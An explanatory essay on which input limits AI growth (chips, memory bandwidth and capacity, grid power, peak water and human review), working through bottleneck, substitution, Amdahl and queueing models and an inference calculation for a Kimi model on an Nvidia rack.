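# Which Bottleneck Limits AI Growth First: Power, Water, Memory, Chips or Human Review

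## What AI growth needs and when an input becomes a bottleneck

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialized chips in large buildings called data centers. How much work these systems can do depends on how many chips companies can buy, power and cool. Where a mistake would be serious, it also depends on people who check the output. Chips, memory, electricity, grid connections, cooling water and human review are inputs to AI growth, and any of them can run short.

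A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the one input that would raise output if more of it were available, while more of any other input would not. Executives and researchers disagree about which input limits AI growth, partly because they use terms loosely. "Memory shortage" can mean three different things. A "power shortage" may be a lack of power plants or a lack of connections to them, and a town can have plenty of water over the year but too little on its hottest day.

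### The inputs behind one answer

When a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, the answer comes from a model, a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, developers feed the network an immense number of examples, and algorithms adjust the weights when it makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model in a data center to answer the lawyer's request, with its weights now fixed, is called inference.

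Training and inference use much the same chips but differ in how much computing they need and when they need it. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the final training run of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and a chatbot's answer at about 10¹⁴, so the run takes as much computing as roughly a trillion answers. Developers use many times that much computing on experiments and abandoned models. Training doesn't take more computing when a model is used more, but every question requires more inference. A free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used in development. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer use more.

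Models process and generate text as tokens, small pieces that are often shorter than a word. The usual measure of inference speed is tokens per second, either per chip or per user. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*, a set of benchmark runs from August 2026, each Nvidia chip handled 4,579 tokens a second while each user received 50. Serving more users on a chip raises the chip's total but slows each user's answer, so the per-chip figure means little without the per-user speed.

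An AI chip is a package of parts from several companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the processors and joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chip generations differ greatly in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. A faster chip counts as more than one, so a site's H100-equivalents can far exceed its number of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

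A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Seventy-two chips fit in a rack a little over two meters tall, and together they draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The power use of whole sites is measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares to the average electricity use of Seattle. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also used the unit when he told a conference in September 2026 that the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*.

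A gigawatt figure can refer to power for the chips, whole servers, all computing equipment or the entire facility, and Epoch AI distinguishes among the four. The 99 sites in its survey have 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment, and the facilities draw 20 to 50 percent more for cooling and other overhead. According to Ostrovsky, the chips use less than half of a facility's power. At 1,000 watts per chip, a one-gigawatt facility therefore runs fewer than 500,000 chips.

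Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Liquid coolant carries the heat from metal plates on the chips to a loop of water, and cooling equipment releases it outdoors. Evaporative cooling evaporates some water to release the heat. Dry cooling draws air over coils instead, which saves water but uses more electricity.

The last input is human review. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "still provide false information at times", so the lawyer should compare the summary with the contract before a client relies on it. Someone who asked for a soup recipe probably would not check it. The unit is the reviewer-hour, one hour of work by a person qualified to judge the output. Converting reviewer-hours into a quantity of AI output requires knowing the standard of checking and the time per item. A reviewer who spot-checks each summary in ten minutes can review six an hour, but may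 manage only one if they reread the whole contract.

### Three meanings of "memory shortage"

A running model has to sit in memory, and the word "shortage" covers three separate obstacles to that.

Memory makers may produce too few chips to meet demand. The same companies make memory for AI chips, phones, cars and game consoles, so buyers in all these industries compete for their output. Epoch AI judged high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in AI chips, "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production in late 2025.

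A single chip may also have too little memory to hold a model, even if the world has plenty. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has a trillion weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates that they fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight HBM stacks on a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each holding at most about 52 gigabytes, for a total of some 412 gigabytes. The model does not fit, so the operator has to split it across several chips, which must then exchange messages constantly. The same memory also holds a working record of each conversation, the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text.

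Bandwidth is the amount of data per second that a chip can move between its memory and its processors. During inference, a chip can process all the words of the contract at once, in a stage called prefill, where calculation usually limits the speed. It then writes the summary one token at a time, in a stage called decode. For every new token, it must read weights from memory again, and the processors often sit idle while the data arrives.

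Figures from Ma and Patterson show that memory with more capacity can have much less bandwidth. A module of ordinary server memory holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes a second. A stack of current HBM holds 48 gigabytes but delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, about 32 times as much. High-bandwidth flash, which several companies are developing, would hold 512 gigabytes per stack and read data at the same rate as HBM. It would greatly ease a capacity shortage without increasing the bandwidth of each stack.

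### Wires, pipes and the hottest day

Power plants generate electricity, and grid interconnection is the approval and equipment that a particular site needs to draw it. A region can have spare generation while a finished data center waits for a substation, and a shortage of generation needs different remedies from a delay in interconnection. Ostrovsky thinks American generation can probably grow to meet demand, since energy costs little compared with chips and anyone who can pay for the chips can likely pay for the power. But grid connections have delayed AI companies, and many have responded by building gas-fired generation on their own sites. A company that does this next to a working grid is often paying to avoid the wait for a connection.

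Grids must also meet the year's highest hourly demand, which a yearly total doesn't show. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could recover 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent.

Water is similar. American data centers directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, while agriculture used some 36.5 trillion, according to Epoch AI. The data centers' use averages about 48 million gallons a day (MGD) nationwide, but a local utility has to size its treatment plant and pipes for the day of highest demand. Its peak water capacity, the most it can deliver in one day, is therefore separate from its yearly supply.

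A user's peaking factor is its highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a typical range of 1.5 to 2.5 for ordinary municipal users. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the factor often reaches 6 for data centers, because evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather. A site that averages 0.2 million gallons per day (MGD) with a factor of 6 needs 1.2 MGD of capacity, most of which is unused for most of the year. The utility may be unable to promise the site its existing capacity, because other customers may already have a claim to it.

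### When a constraint binds, and for whom

A company with 100,000 chips, a grid connection that can power 60,000 of them and enough peak water capacity to cool 80,000 can run only 60,000. More chips or water would not raise that number, so power is the bottleneck. If the utility then enlarges the connection to power 90,000 chips, the company can run 80,000, and water becomes the bottleneck.

Headroom is the available supply of an input divided by the amount now needed. At the start, the company's headroom was 0.6 for power and 0.8 for water. Both were short, but only power limited output, because its headroom was lower. How long power remains the limit depends on its lead time, the time between ordering new capacity and being able to use it.

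Two companies can truthfully name different bottlenecks. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. "It's not a supply issue of chips," he said, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025). Microsoft lacked power and what Nadella called shells, which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains as empty buildings with power and water already in place. A few weeks later TSMC's management told investors nearly the opposite. According to VectorShift's summary of the call, TSMC's customers reported that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the real bottleneck.

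TSMC's account is secondhand, and a chip maker has good reason to tell investors that its product is the scarce one. Nadella's is slightly more credible because he was admitting something awkward, though it covers only one company. The two accounts could both be true, because a buyer runs out first of whichever it didn't secure early, chips or powered buildings to put them in. Neither shows what limits the industry as a whole. If one company has idle chips and another has empty powered buildings, moving the chips would raise total output without anyone making more chips or adding more powered buildings.

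The bottleneck depends on location as much as on the buyer. Stan (2026) reports in *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour* that executives named electricity and skilled labor as the limits and described a wait of 42 weeks, compared with years in Europe. Smaller installations also face bottlenecks. In an interview reported in *Edge inference hits power and cooling limits, not GPU supply* (Anthony, 2026), Jack Hogan, an executive at the technology reseller SHI, said that power, cooling and networking, rather than chip supply, limit edge inference, which means running models close to where people use them.

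The workload can change which input is the bottleneck, even within one rack. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 chips serving requests of 8,000 input tokens each. Memory bandwidth was the limit until about 870 people shared the rack, after which calculation speed was. With 25,000 tokens per request, the limit switched at 130 people. The calculation is idealized and real racks fall short of it, but it means that two tenants with identical hardware could correctly name different bottlenecks. Epoch AI also estimated that most of the world's newest Nvidia chips could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on how much text each request contains.

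An input can be expensive without being the bottleneck. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon expects higher prices for components, including memory, to add $20 billion to its 2026 spending, and that it still expects to fall short of demand. A company in that position may be paying more for memory while a different input limits how much it can supply.

### Limits that people can waive

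Managers cannot waive physical limits. A chip needs electricity to run, and 500 gigabytes of weights do not fit in 412 gigabytes of memory. Operators can reduce what they need, for instance by serving a smaller model, or substitute one input for another. A site short of water can install dry cooling, which uses more power. A regulator can approve a grid connection faster, but that does not increase the current the line can carry.

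Human review differs from the other inputs because a firm can skip it and still deliver the work. Suppose a firm's system drafts 1,000 contract summaries a day, and its ten reviewers each have six hours for checking. At ten minutes per summary, they can check 360. If the firm releases only checked summaries, review is the bottleneck, and more chips would not increase output. If the firm releases all 1,000, review no longer limits volume, but clients receive 640 summaries that nobody checked. If 5 percent of drafts contain a serious mistake, about 32 of those 640 will have one.

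A firm can also take a middle course between these two policies by checking a sample or checking everything less carefully. How firmly review limits output depends on the law, contract or company rule that requires it, and breaches are hard to see. Unlike a power shortage, which leaves chips visibly idle, skipped review makes the output figures look better, and the mistakes may surface months later or never. If the firm in the example doubled its computing and kept the same ten reviewers, it would send out 2,000 summaries a day, with about 82 undetected mistakes.

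## How several limits combine in theory

The simplest theory of bottlenecks assumes fixed proportions. Every unit of output needs a set amount of each input, and no input can replace another. If Sᵢ is the supply of input i, and aᵢ is the amount of it that one unit of output needs, then

output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, S₃/a₃, …)

where "min" means the smallest number in the list. Biologists call this Liebig's law of the minimum and apply it to plants, whose growth depends on the scarcest nutrient.

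Suppose each working AI chip needs one processor, eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and 2 kilowatts of facility power. An industry with 1 million processors, 6.4 million stacks and 1.8 million kilowatts has enough processors for 1 million chips, enough memory for 800,000 and enough power for 900,000, so it can run only 800,000. Eight more stacks would allow one more chip, so a stack has a shadow price (the value of one more unit of a limited input) of one eighth of a chip. Another processor or kilowatt would add nothing, so both have a shadow price of zero.

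If memory makers deliver another 1 million stacks, there is enough memory for 925,000 chips, but power limits the industry to running 900,000. The shadow price of a kilowatt is now half a chip, and that of a stack is zero. A shadow price therefore holds only for small changes. A buyer who used the original shadow price to value an order of 1.6 million stacks would expect 200,000 more chips but get only 100,000.

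### How long until an input binds

An input that is plentiful today can become the bottleneck if demand grows faster than supply. Let D be the amount of the input needed now and S the supply, so that headroom H is S/D. If the need multiplies by g_D each year and the supply by g_S, then after t years the need is D × g_Dᵗ and the supply is S × g_Sᵗ. The input binds when the two are equal, which happens when H = (g_D/g_S)ᵗ. Taking logarithms gives

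t = ln(H) / (ln g_D − ln g_S)

An input is already short if its headroom is below one. If its headroom is above one, it will never become a limit as long as supply grows at least as fast as demand.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Suppose demand grows at a similar rate, 3.4 times a year. The other figures here are invented. Chip supply starts at twice demand and grows 2.5 times a year, while power supply starts at four times demand and grows 1.3 times a year. Chips would bind after ln 2 / (ln 3.4 − ln 2.5), or about 2.3 years. Power would bind sooner despite its larger initial surplus, after ln 4 / (ln 3.4 − ln 1.3), or about 1.4 years, because its supply grows more slowly.

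Once power becomes the limit, output can grow only by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is slower than the chip supply grows. Chips therefore won't become the limit at 2.3 years unless somebody relieves the power shortage first.

The formula's result is very sensitive to the growth rate of supply when supply grows almost as fast as demand. If chip supply grew by a factor of 3 a year instead of 2.5, it would meet demand for 5.5 years instead of 2.3. If it grew by less than a factor of about 2.1 a year, chips would limit growth before power did. If power supply grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 1.3, it would meet demand for only three months longer.

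Demand for an input can also grow more slowly than demand for AI. If better chips cut the power needed per unit of computing by a quarter each year, the need for power would grow by a factor of 2.55 a year rather than 3.4, and power would last 2.1 years. Lead times also matter. If new power capacity takes two years to arrive and existing capacity runs out in 1.4, a company that orders today would get it about seven months too late.

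### When one input can replace another

Few inputs have to be used in fixed proportions. A lab with too few chips can design its experiments more carefully, and a data center can save water with dry cooling, which uses more power. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a firm that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more computing per worker.

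The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. For research computing K and research labor L, with a weight γ between 0 and 1, it is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ) at σ = 1 and approaches the minimum rule as σ approaches 0. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table below holds computing fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight and starts from an output of 1.

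| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor can raise output above 2, but at 1 or more output has no ceiling. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity is below 1, because output stays finite even with infinite amounts of every other task. They estimate that 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 and had only kept improving the machines they already used. The estimate illustrates weak links but doesn't test for them, because Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1. They also relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, and they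 call this a "heroic measurement".

If computing and research labor are substitutes, an AI lab short of chips could make progress by adding researchers, human or artificial. If they are complements, the extra researchers would soon lack the computing to test their ideas. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no good estimate of how easily one can replace the other, and pointed to figures from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing.

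Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When they measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models, instead of by raw calculations, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing and labor must be used in fixed proportions.

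The two results differ because they measure the price of computing in different units. Relative to wages, a calculation became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so quickly. Labs shifted their spending toward computing by either measure. Buyers spend a larger share on an input that gets relatively cheaper if the inputs are substitutes, and on one that gets relatively more expensive if they are complements.

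Neither estimate is strong. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every lab in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments a lab can run, so they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but a value below one indicates complements rather than substitutes, although 0.89 is too close to one to settle which applies.

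Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the pair's findings as inconclusive. They ask labs to publish what they spend on experimental computing over time and by research area, which would replace the weakest assumption with data.

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. The constant-elasticity formula describes how inputs combine at one moment, but research also produces better algorithms, which let the same chips do more later. A lab with a fixed number of chips might therefore keep easing its own shortage. How far this helps depends again on the unit of computing. If small experiments are good enough, better algorithms allow more of them. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, better algorithms enlarge the models and the research budget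 in the same proportion, so the number of experiments stays the same.

### Review as the part that does not speed up

When AI speeds up drafting but not checking, the checking limits how much faster the whole job can go. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share P of the work becomes N times faster and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law, as given in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), is

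speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

Suppose a lawyer spends four hours drafting a contract and one hour checking it. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the whole job becomes 3.6 times faster. Even if drafting takes no time, the hour of checking remains, so the job becomes only five times faster. The same limit applies to any job in which a fifth of the work cannot speed up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives a less favorable case from chip design, where making a fifth of the work 20 times faster makes the whole only 1.235 times faster.

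The law assumes that the slow part stays the same size. If the lawyer needs two hours to check a contract that somebody else drafted, the maximum falls from 5 to 2.5. If software does half of the original hour's work, the maximum rises to 10.

The fivefold limit also assumes fixed proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. With unlimited AI labor, the most research that L people can produce is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If people must still do a fifth of the tasks, an elasticity of zero gives Amdahl's fivefold limit. Tadepalli's main value of 0.61 gives 62-fold, and 0.83, the top of the paper's range, gives about 13,000-fold. A small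 human share can therefore limit research severely or hardly at all, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well. A low elasticity is more plausible for compulsory review, because if a rule requires a person to check every contract, extra drafts cannot replace the check.

Amdahl's law gives the time for one job. A firm with many jobs can draft tomorrow's contracts while its lawyers check today's. Its daily output then follows the minimum rule, with reviewers as one of the inputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies this reasoning to the company's own programmers, arguing that if they can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

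Delays begin before reviewers reach full capacity, because work arrives unevenly. In a simple queue with one reviewer, λ items arrive per hour and the reviewer can check μ per hour. If items arrive at random, and most checks are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution), the average time from arrival to a finished check is 1/(μ − λ). For a reviewer who can check six summaries an hour, this gives:

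| Summaries arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time until checked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours |

Each check takes ten minutes on average, and the summary spends the rest of the time waiting. Going from 5 to 5.9 summaries an hour adds 18 percent to the work done but makes each summary take ten times as long. A team that shares one queue can run closer to full capacity before delays become serious, but its delays also rise sharply as it nears that limit.

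Delay also depends on how much checking times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula in which the average wait before a check begins is

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average task time

where ρ is the share of reviewers' time in use and c² measures how widely task times vary around their average. They argue that AI can lower the average while increasing the variation, because a few mistakes slip through review and come back as long repairs.

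For example, suppose four tasks arrive every five hours. Each takes one hour by hand, and the average wait is two hours. With AI, each takes ten minutes to check, but one in twenty needs ten more hours of repair. The average human time per task falls by a third, from 60 minutes to 40, but the average wait rises to about four and a half hours. A manager who measured only the time per task would see the improvement and miss the longer wait.

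If more work arrives than reviewers can check, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows without limit. The firm drafts 1,000 summaries a day and can check 360. If it held back the unchecked ones, its backlog after five days would be 3,200, about nine days of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing review where mistakes are costly, points out that an institution with fixed review capacity can limit its backlog only by accepting a falling share of a growing flow. If the firm's drafts multiplied by 3.4 each year, its ten reviewers could check 36 percent of them now, 11 percent in a year and 3 percent in two.

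Reviewers under pressure may also lower their standards. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the best response to a long queue is to check only the riskier drafts, and check those less thoroughly. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers. If people do behave this way, a shortage of review would partly show up as missed mistakes, so waiting times would understate it.

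### When several limits bind at once

The minimum rule normally gives one bottleneck, but an industry can have several at the same time.

The most common reason is probably that buyers and regions have different shortages. Suppose the north of a country has enough chips for 100 units of computing but power for only 60, while the south has chips for 50 and power for 100. Together they produce 110 units. The national totals are chips for 150 and power for 160, so the minimum rule would predict 150 units, with chips as the bottleneck. In fact, output would rise with more power in the north or more chips in the south, but not with more chips in the north.

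The stages of a project can also limit it together. If a company waits 24 months for a grid connection and then spends six months installing chips, saving a month at either stage brings the opening forward by a month. If it can install the chips while it waits, only a faster grid connection brings the opening forward.

Careful planning can make limits coincide. A company that knows its future needs has no reason to pay for surplus inputs, so it would buy just enough of each, and they would all run out together. Output would then rise only if the company added more of every input. Plant scientists have a similar idea, called the multiple limitation hypothesis. Rubio, Zhu and Lynch (2003) tested it against the law of the minimum in experiments on duckweed, reported in *A Critical Test of the Two Prevailing Theories of Plant Response*.

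Uncertainty changes the best plan. *Evolutionary balancing of fitness limiting factors* models an organism that gathers two essential resources in an unpredictable environment. The organism does best by gathering extra of the resource that is easier to gather, and which one runs short varies over time. A data center company in the same position would hold spare power, since electricity costs little compared with chips, and would rarely leave chips idle. Microsoft has described the opposite situation, in which it had chips that it could not plug in. One explanation is that powered buildings took longer to get than it had planned, so lead time mattered more than cost.

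Partial substitution also makes it harder to separate limiting inputs from non-limiting ones. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the labor, 1 percent more computing raises output by about 0.91 percent, and 1 percent more labor raises it by 0.09 percent. Both inputs have a positive shadow price, though computing is clearly scarcer. Even in biology, the minimum rule is only approximate. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* found it less accurate than two other models for algae and plants that were short of two nutrients at once.

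### Testing a calculator based on the minimum rule

A teaching calculator from Stanford applies the minimum rule to AI computing by taking the lowest of four supply growth rates. Its default rates are 45 percent a year for chip production, 28 percent for memory bandwidth, 15 percent for energy and 35 percent for networks, against 310 percent for demand. Energy has the lowest supply rate, so the calculator displays it as the current bottleneck.

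But the current bottleneck also depends on headroom, so it may not be the input with the lowest growth rate. Suppose energy has threefold headroom and memory bandwidth has 1.5-fold. At the calculator's rates, memory would start to limit output in about four months and energy in about ten. Memory would then be the tighter limit for about six years, until energy's slower growth made energy scarcer.

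In the long run, if growth rates are constant and inputs are needed in fixed proportions, the slowest-growing input becomes the limit, however much headroom it starts with. Tadepalli reaches a similar result for AI research when inputs can partly replace one another. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on the lower of two returns, one from AI learning to do more research tasks and one from AI using computing more efficiently. In Tadepalli's simulations, the return from efficiency was lower in 80 percent of cases. The calculator would be a better guide to the eventual bottleneck than to today's.

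Even for that purpose, its default rates aren't comparable. The chip rate covers all the computing power manufactured in a year, while the memory rate covers the improvement from one chip generation to the next. Total memory bandwidth also grows with the number of chips, so the 28 percent rate for memory understates its growth. The 45 percent rate for chips is far below the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite. And 15 percent more energy supports more than 15 percent more computing if newer chips use less energy per calculation.

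Two of the suggested exercises are flawed for related reasons. In one, users raise chip growth to 80 percent to see the bottleneck move to energy, but energy already has the lowest growth rate at the default settings, so the bottleneck does not move. In the other, users set all four rates to about 60 percent, which is supposed to leave no single bottleneck. But equal growth leaves the ratios between supplies unchanged, so the scarcest input today would stay the scarcest.

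Stanford calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and lists several of its omissions, including regional differences and the fact that more chips need more energy. In the north-south example, a version that used supply levels instead of growth rates would still overstate output by 40 units. To avoid that error, it would have to apply the minimum rule to each region separately and then add the results.

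## Memory bandwidth in calculations and benchmarks

Computation usually limits prefill, in which a model reads the prompt, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode, in which it writes the answer. This is because a chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens in prefill, but for only one in decode for a single user, where each new token depends on the ones before it.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, can do 720 quadrillion calculations a second with four-bit numbers and move 576 trillion bytes a second from memory. In the time it takes to move one byte, it can do 1,250 calculations. Memory bandwidth therefore limits tasks that need fewer than 1,250 calculations per byte, and computing speed limits tasks that need more. Engineers call this comparison roofline analysis, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes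 it as a way to see how well hardware suits a workload.

A four-bit weight fills half a byte, and the chip does two calculations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Decoding for one user therefore involves only four calculations per byte read from memory, so the processors are idle almost all the time. In prefill, a weight used for every token of an 8,000-token prompt gives 32,000 calculations per byte, so the processors are busy and the memory is idle some of the time.

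Operators make decode more efficient by processing many users' requests at once. The number of requests processed together is the batch size. Each fetch of the weights serves the whole batch, so serving 1,000 users at once takes no more weight traffic than serving 100.

But part of the traffic grows with the number of users. For each token, a model computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. The key-value cache (KV cache) stores them, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for the whole text at each new token. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip reads all of it to generate each of that user's tokens.

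Larger batches also slow each user's answer. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, published tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks in November 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system produced 804 tokens a second in total when handling five simultaneous requests and 48,929 when handling 1,536. Each user's speed fell from 161 to 32 tokens a second. The time within which 90 percent of answers began rose from 0.2 seconds to 9.2.

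### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that a GB200 rack switches from the bandwidth limit to the computing limit at about 870 users rests on one rule:

time = max(compute time, data-movement time)

A chip can calculate with one layer of the model while it fetches the next, so the minimum rule applies here to time instead of supply, and the slower activity determines the overall speed.

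The model is Kimi K2.6, and each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For each token, Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights and does about 64 billion calculations. Reading one prompt therefore takes 512 trillion calculations, or 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's full speed. Attention, the step that compares each token with the earlier ones, brings the total time to about 1 millisecond.

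The rack takes 0.868 milliseconds to fetch all 500 gigabytes of weights. It does this once in prefill and 1,000 times in decode. It also reads each user's cache 1,000 times, and that cache averages about 278 megabytes.

| Stage | Compute time | Data-movement time |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × B |
| Decode | 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B |

If the rack finished prefill before it started decode, the memory would be mostly idle in the first stage and the processors in the second. Chunked prefill avoids this by cutting new prompts into pieces and processing them while the rack writes other users' answers. The rule then applies to the totals for both stages:

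time ≈ max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The two times are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, each extra user adds output because the weights have to be read from memory anyway. Above it, extra users slow one another down without increasing total output.

| Users | Compute time | Data-movement time | Rack's output (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
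| 100 | 0.15 s | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 0.60 s | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 1.87 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Without chunked prefill, 870 users would wait about 2.2 seconds for their answers instead of 1.3, and the rack's output would fall to 400,000 tokens a second.

Epoch AI gives the compute time for decode as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in the formula for the full cycle. The table uses the full-cycle formula. With 0.3 milliseconds, the crossover would be about 1,090 users.

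The crossover falls to 130 users at 25,000 input tokens because the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the calculations for attention grow with the square of the length. At 8,000 tokens, each extra user adds about 1 millisecond more calculation time than data-movement time. A crossover at 130 users implies that this difference has grown to nearly 7 milliseconds per user.

### From an ideal rack to the world's supply

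Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, and found that the formulas overestimated real speeds fivefold on average. The runs came from InferenceX, a public set of tests that SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as independent of chip vendors.

Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to the data. Chips reached 65 percent of their stated calculation speed and 30 percent of their stated bandwidth, and each decoding step took an extra 5 milliseconds. That delay adds 5 seconds to a 1,000-token answer, while the ideal rack needs only 1.3 seconds for all 870 users.

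Dividing the compute time by 0.65 and the data-movement time by 0.30 also raises the crossover from 870 users to about 4,500, so bandwidth is the limit over a much wider range than in the ideal rack. Memory bandwidth explains only part of this change, because the 30 percent also reflects time that chips spend sending data to one another, which Epoch AI didn't model separately.

With the corrections, a rack's output falls from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. This is an extrapolation, because the largest tests used systems much smaller than a full rack. Epoch AI applied the same method to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. For answers of 1,000 tokens, they could together produce:

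| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, while total tokens processed fall by less than a factor of 3, so most of the drop comes from processing more input for each answer. An estimate of the world's token supply is of little use unless it states the length of the requests.

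The next most important assumption is probably that every request is new. Epoch AI modeled single questions, but a coding agent works through a task in many steps and sends nearly the same growing text at each one. SemiAnalysis found that such sessions take more than 95 percent of their context from the cache, which leaves the model little new text to process. If prefill computation fell by 95 percent in the 8,000-token example, the ideal rack's crossover would rise from 870 users to about 17,000. With the lower figure of 0.3 milliseconds for decode, bandwidth would be the limit at any number of users.

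Caching may also explain an apparent contradiction in Epoch AI's article. Its formulas make long requests reach the computing limit sooner, but it later calls them "more deeply memory-bound". The formulas are right when the model reads a long text for the first time, and the later description is right when the text is already in the cache. A law firm that uploads a new contract and a programmer whose agent is on its fiftieth step could therefore send requests of the same length and run into different limits. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues more broadly that agents' needs for calculation, bandwidth and memory capacity vary so much that operators will want different kinds of hardware for them.

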